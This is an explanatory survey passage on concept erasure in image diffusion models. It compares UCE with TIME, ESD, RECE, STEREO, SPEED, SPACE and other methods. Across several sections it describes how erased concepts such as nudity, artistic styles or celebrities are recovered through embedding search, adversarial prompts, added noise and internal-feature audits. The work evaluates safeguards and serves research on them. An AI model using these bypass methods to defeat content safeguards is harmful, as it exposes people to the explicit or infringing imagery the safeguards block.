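To find the limit on erasing artists, the team took 1,000 names, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, FID was 15.1, close to the unedited model's 14.5, and CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.4 and CLIP score fell to 21.1. The test changes two things at once, since each extra artist erased is one fewer preserved. The team suspected that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. In a separate test that erased only ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others to keep artists on neither list nearly unchanged.

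### Did UCE really leave other concepts alone?

Later tests gave conflicting results on this. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased five of the same ten object classes at once and tried to keep the other five. UCE removed the erased classes completely, but the classifier recognized only 23.4% of images of the classes meant to be kept, down from 78.0%. This was the lowest score among the six methods compared; ESD scored 41.2%.

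*EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the reverse. It erased one concept at a time, such as "cat", and tested lookalikes such as tigers and panthers. Of five methods, UCE preserved the lookalikes best. After its edit, 82.7% were recognized, compared with 85.0% before the edit and 64% to 66% for the other methods. UCE was also the worst at erasing. CLIP still recognized the erased object in 41.8% of images, and in 68.3% when the prompt used a synonym or subtype such as "kitten" or "tabby".

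The two tests differ in the number of concepts and probably also in the strength of each edit. UCE erased neighboring concepts along with all its targets in the first test, while in the second it spared the neighbors but left much of the target behind. Neither result supports the UCE paper's claim of both strong erasure and low interference, at least for closely related concepts.

Even where UCE kept a concept recognizable, the images got worse. After it erased "cat", images of related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws. Eleven people compared pairs of images of non-erased concepts and preferred the unedited model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. When Amara and colleagues added lookalikes to the list of protected concepts, images of the lookalikes improved, but the erased concept gradually came back. UCE's equation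 predicts this, because protected embeddings close to the target counteract the edit.

The choice of replacement matters too. Bui and colleagues mapped the same object to different replacements and measured the effect on 24 other concepts. An empty prompt, UCE's usual choice for moderation, harmed concepts close to the erased one. A synonym did little harm but barely erased the object. A closely related concept worked best, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer". Their method, AGE, searches for such a replacement during fine-tuning. It kept 73.6% of the protected classes while erasing 98.1% of the targets.

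### Changing the equation: SPEED and SPACE

Interference grows with the number of erased concepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) erased up to 100 celebrities and measured how often a face classifier still recognized 100 others. They compared UCE with their own method, *SPEED*, and with MACE (Mass Concept Erasure). For each concept, MACE trains a small add-on to the attention weights that suppresses the concept where it would appear in the image. It then merges all the add-ons into the model with a closed-form solution.

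| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 5 seconds |

The unedited model scored 89.7%. The classifier recognized none of the 100 erased celebrities after UCE, and recognized them in about 5% to 6% of their images after MACE or SPEED.

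SPEED keeps UCE's erasure term but makes preservation a strict constraint instead of a penalty. UCE minimizes the sum of an erasure error and a preservation error, so a better erasure can come with some damage to protected concepts, and that damage accumulates over many edits. SPEED permits only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix for which $\Delta c_j = 0$ for every protected concept. It does this by restricting the edit to the null space, the directions in the embedding space that are orthogonal to every protected concept's embedding. The edit that protected poppies exactly in the two-number example was of this kind.

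Each protected concept that isn't a combination of the others removes one free direction, so a long list can leave none for the edit. Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list. They compute what the erasure would do with no protection, and keep only the concepts that it would shift more than average. They then add slightly altered copies of those concepts, and require the outputs for the prompt's start marker and for the empty prompt to stay exactly the same. When they erased Van Gogh, these refinements lowered the FID between images generated before and after the edit in the styles of four other artists from 50.4 to 29.4.

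Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, address the opposite problem, erasure that is too weak. Stable Diffusion XL has about 340 million key and value weights, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. After UCE erased Van Gogh from the larger model, CLIP still recognized the style in 86% of images, and after SPEED in 92%. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective:

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i,j} |W'_{ij}| .$$

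This favors large changes to a few weights over tiny changes to all of them, and it sets 80% to 90% of the weights to zero. Because the absolute values prevent a one-step solution, SPACE alternates between a small step that reduces UCE's error and a step that shrinks every weight toward zero. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes.

Recognition of Van Gogh, the erasure target, fell to 72%, but recognition of Picasso, who was not a target, fell further, from 100% to 58%. The penalty applies to the weights themselves rather than to how much they change, so it also shrinks weights unrelated to Van Gogh, which may explain the damage to Picasso. SPACE has a clearer advantage on nudity. With Stable Diffusion XL, it reduced the number of explicit images on a set of I2P prompts from 61 to 16, compared with 37 for UCE.

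### UCE on newer image generators

GEM's developers couldn't apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The paper compared UCE with LocoEdit, which limits a closed-form edit to the layers that matter most for the concept, and with its own method, BLOCK. BLOCK replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image network with a trained imitation whose internal features are easier to separate. It then redirects the features that represent the concept to the output for an empty prompt.

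UCE performed well on objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed the target from 84.5% of images, compared with 68.0% for BLOCK and 37.9% for LocoEdit. BLOCK preserved other objects better, though (93.0% against UCE's 82.2%). On FLUX, BLOCK did better than UCE on both measures.

UCE showed no measurable erasure of style on FLUX. The vision-language model that judged the images failed to recognize the target style in 67.4% of UCE's output and 68.2% of the unedited model's. UCE did have an effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rate was 61.8% with UCE and 37.9% without it.

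Kumar and colleagues also removed up to ten styles one after another, as a company might when new complaints arrive. UCE's combined score for removal and retention dropped sharply as the edits accumulated, and UCE scored higher when it made them all at once. BLOCK gives the same result either way, but it first needs about 100 minutes of training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whereas UCE needs a few seconds of preparation and half a second per concept.

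## Whether an erased concept is gone from the model

In the abstract of the 2023 ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method removes a concept permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they wrote, more cautiously, that users could not easily circumvent it. They were contrasting ESD with safety filters like the one first released with Stable Diffusion, which censored explicit images but could be turned off by anyone who had the code. A change to the weights can't be turned off this way, but the concept may still be in the model. Later in 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues recovered erased concepts from models edited with seven methods, including ESD and UCE, without changing any weights (*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*).

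### How the old output stays within reach

An edit like TIME's or UCE's changes the keys and values that certain text embeddings produce. The layers that generate shapes and textures keep their old weights, so they will still generate red roses if they receive the old keys and values. Erasure therefore fails if another input can produce those keys and values.

In the two-number example, one can. TIME's edit with $\lambda = 0.1$ moved the output for roses from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.91)$. But the edited matrix now gives

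$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.91 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the input $(1, -0.91)$ yields exactly what roses yielded before the edit. A preservation list doesn't prevent this. In UCE's version of the example, which protects poppies, the input $(1, 3)$ has the same effect. Both edited matrices are invertible, so every output still has an input that leads to it.

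In a real model, one embedding feeds all 32 key and value matrices, so an input that restores one matrix's old output may not restore the others'. But a near match seems to be enough. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a model from which UCE had erased nudity. The word "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but the embedding that came closest to restoring the matrices' old outputs produced nude images again.

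### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

The most direct evidence on UCE comes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). Gandikota and Bau, who helped develop both ESD and UCE, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a test of their own methods.

The paper distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model is steered away from the concept when a prompt names it, but can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept under any conditions. Inputs other than the concept's name should therefore still produce the concept after avoidance but not after removal, though removal may also damage related concepts.

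Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting 10 objects and three artistic styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They tested UCE, the two versions of ESD, two methods designed to resist recovery of the concept (RECE and STEREO), and two blunter methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task vector method fine-tunes the model to make the concept more likely, then changes the weights in the opposite direction.

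The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept. Lower is better in the first three columns, which cover the erased concept, and higher is better in the last, which covers unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Search over input embeddings | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
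| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful on the usual test, which uses ordinary prompts, but they differ under the search over input embeddings. The search raised UCE's figure from 4.4% to 71.2%, not far below the unedited model's roughly 78% on the same concepts. STEREO's figure rose only from 0.0% to 6.3%, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model's accuracy on unrelated concepts, so it doesn't show how much either method reduced it.

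The two versions of ESD help explain the pattern because they share a training target but change different layers. The erased concept reappeared about twice as often with ESD-x, which trains cross-attention, as with ESD-u, which trains the other layers. The two performed almost equally well on unrelated concepts. This result would be expected if much of the ability to draw a concept lies outside cross-attention, in layers that TIME and UCE don't change.

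The search itself may supply the concept, since examples of the concept guide it. If that fully explained the results, the search should have worked on every model, but it recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent and STEREO also left models that draw unrelated things badly, so some of their resistance to the search may come from general damage.

The search needs access to the model's internals, so a company that runs an edited model on its own servers and accepts only text is less exposed. Someone who can download an edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also download the original, so they have little need to recover the concept from the edited one. The search therefore matters most for developers who want to release an edited model and keep the unedited one private.

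Lu and colleagues also tested the edited models without searching for an input. In one test, they ran the first 5 of 50 steps on the original model and had the edited model finish the image. This produced a recognizable example of the erased concept in 42.7% of cases for UCE and 3.2% for STEREO. When the original model ran the first 10 steps, the figures were 62.1% and 21.2%, so STEREO's removal is not complete either, although by then the original model has done part of the generation. Adding extra random noise during generation brought the concept back in 21.9% of cases for UCE and 1.1% for STEREO. In some cases, the noise recovered a church after both kinds of input search had failed.

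In the inpainting test, the model fills in a masked part of an image of the concept. A classifier recognized the concept in 69.1% of the results for UCE and 63.8% for STEREO, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These scores overstate how much of the concept remains, because the classifier saw the whole image, including the part the model hadn't drawn, and can recognize the concept even if the model filled the gap with something else. CLIP similarity within the masked area alone is more informative, and was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

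The images that replace an erased concept fit the distinction fairly well. As gradient ascent or the task vector method became stronger, the model tended to produce one closely related substitute, as if it were still following the prompt but could no longer generate the target. ESD's replacements were more varied. The two categories overlap, though, since the task vector model resisted the embedding search but still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

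### RECE: erasing what the first edit missed

RECE, by Gong and colleagues, builds directly on UCE. After a UCE edit, it finds the embedding that now best represents the erased concept, erases that embedding with the same equation, and repeats. Erasing nudity takes three rounds, and erasing a style takes one. RECE changes the same 2.23% of the denoising network's weights as UCE but takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE.

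On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. RECE changed ordinary images slightly more than UCE did, with an FID relative to the original model's output of 2.82, compared with 1.82 for UCE. RECE also removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, because Stable Diffusion depicts almost only women for RECE's keyword, "nudity".

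RECE cut the success rate of a red-teaming tool that needs no access to the weights from 33.1% under UCE to 13.4%. For a tool that uses the weights, the rate fell only from 79.6% to 65.5%. The second result is consistent with the 58.2% that Lu and colleagues measured with their embedding search.

The two-number example suggests why more rounds don't simply solve the problem. Suppose the editor redirects both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.91)$ to $(1, 1)$. Only one matrix does this exactly:

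$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No input now gives $(1, 0)$, so no prompt can produce the red roses. But the sky at $(0, 1)$ now gives $(0, 0)$ and disappears. In 768 dimensions, removing one direction does far less harm, but it also leaves many others available. Gong and colleagues found that directly erasing the calculated embeddings spoiled images of unrelated things, so they added a penalty that keeps those embeddings short, and they stopped once the embeddings no longer produced nudity.

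RECE does make a large difference with ordinary prompts. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images from each edited model with prompts that named the erased concept. A detector found nudity in 16.4% of images after UCE, 9.8% after ESD and 1.4% after RECE, compared with 88.2% for the unedited model. For churches, the figures were 85.9% after UCE and 7.0% after RECE, although UCE's developers had measured 8.4% after UCE. Zhu recomputed the UCE edits, so different settings may explain much of the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat any single UCE figure as typical.

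Zhu also proposed a measure that treats erasure as a matter of degree. If $P$ is the probability that the edited model generates the concept, the barrier is

$$B = -\log P.$$

Zhu estimates the barrier from the smallest amount of steering that makes the model produce the concept. For nudity, the estimate was 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. Zhu acknowledges that these numbers are useful only for ranking, since a concept that gets through 1.4% of the time has a barrier of about 4.3. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the one with the higher estimate let the concept through less often. The measurements also indicated which directions to edit next. On ordinary prompts, which are the easiest test, a further closed-form edit reduced nudity in UCE's output from 16.2% to none in 1,500 images.

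### STEREO: training against recovery

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) gave up the closed-form approach in *STEREO*. Their method first alternates between erasing a concept and searching for inputs that restore it, which it collects. Doing only this protects well against text attacks but badly degrades image quality, with FID rising from 14.1 to 50.3 when the concept was nudity. STEREO therefore discards that model, returns to the original and erases the concept once, using the collected inputs together with 200 sentences that place the concept in varied settings. These sentences are meant to preserve what appears alongside the concept, such as the sky behind a parachute.

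When STEREO's developers tested the erasure of nudity, an embedding search succeeded in 4.2% of cases against STEREO, 46.3% against RECE and 70.5% against UCE. The search succeeded more often against STEREO's other edits, with rates of 9.8% for tench (a fish) and 17.0% for Van Gogh's style. After the nudity edit, FID was 15.7 and CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.2, which the developers regard as a small loss.

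The 52.8% accuracy on unrelated concepts in Lu and colleagues' test suggests a larger loss than FID and CLIP score do. Those metrics average over a broad mix of images and may miss the loss of particular objects. *SuMa* (2025), which introduced a competing method, also reports that STEREO blocks recovery but lowers image quality. SuMa maps the whole range of embeddings that express a concept onto that of a close neighbor, so that a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. STEREO's developers acknowledge that it may not erase several concepts at once while staying robust, and that its repeated searches take much longer than a closed-form edit.

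### Many descriptions in place of one keyword

UCE identifies a concept by its name, but a prompt can describe the concept without naming it, as "the first Black U.S. president" does for Barack Obama. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) introduced Diversified Unlearning, which replaces the single keyword with a set of descriptions. For methods that fine-tune the model, it trains on prompts that show the target in different situations. For UCE, it blends the keyword's embedding with a 0.1% share of the embeddings of related phrases, and adds those phrases to the preservation set.

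The results for UCE are mixed, although the developers report consistent improvements. Nudity detections on I2P fell from 253 to 196, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 31.3 to 29.3. When they erased ten celebrities, a vision-language model's rating of how much the images resembled those celebrities fell from 4.5 to 2.8 out of 100. The rating for other celebrities, whom the edit should have preserved, also fell, from 31.4 to 24.4. Erasure of the video game character Mario got worse, as the resemblance rating rose from 21.8 to 26.6.

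The main recovery test also doesn't settle whether the method makes UCE harder to undo, because it used a fine-tuning method called AP instead. In that test, the resemblance score for celebrities recovered under added noise fell from 39.6 to 14.9. Adversarial prompts for nudity still succeeded about 40% of the time, down from about 50%.

These changes to UCE all leave the layers outside cross-attention unedited. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) describes a method that makes closed-form edits to both cross-attention and self-attention, where parts of the image exchange information, and then fine-tunes both. Its developers report that attacks on it succeeded about one-fifth as often as attacks on the best competing method.

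### An audit inside the edited models

Most of these tests judge a model by its output for a given input. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined the activity of the model's internal layers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model, so they could compare it with the edited model feature by feature. They selected features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit, gave the edited model the original model's responses for those features, and checked whether the concept returned.

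The audit covered six methods, including UCE, ESD, MACE and SPEED, and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable test images. In about a fifth of all candidate cases, the edited model still drew the concept when a prompt named it. The audit counted a concept as having returned if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than after a random intervention of the same kind. This happened in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28, and both exceptions were ESD-u edits. Styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in 14 of 39. After UCE, for example, the detector found cats in 76% of images and nudity in 59%, but Van Gogh's style in 15% and Pikachu in none.

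These figures are probably too high because Shi and colleagues ran each audit in two configurations and counted the better result on the same test scenes. Individually, the configurations succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. When the researchers fixed everything in advance and generated new images for cats after applying UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 for the random control. The detector also accepted some images of cat fur without a cat. In a small sample, however, human raters found a recognizable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

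The audit adds information from the original model, and the same intervention can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The audit therefore can't measure how much of the concept the edited model has kept. It supports the narrower claim that the edited network can often still generate the erased object when given the right internal signals.

### Changing a default is a different goal

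Bui (2025), in the slides *Erasing Concepts*, groups TIME's objective with UCE's as "attention-based erasing". The equations justify the grouping, but Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov designed TIME to change a default. After an edit that makes roses blue by default, a user should still be able to get red ones by asking for them. Erasure is harder because it has to block every request for the concept, including indirect ones, and UCE uses much the same equation for that task.

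The same outcome can therefore be a success for one goal and a failure for the other. For example, after TIME's gender edits toward women, prompts that explicitly asked for men still mostly produced men. TIME's developers wanted that result, but it would have been a failure if they had been trying to erase men from the model's output.
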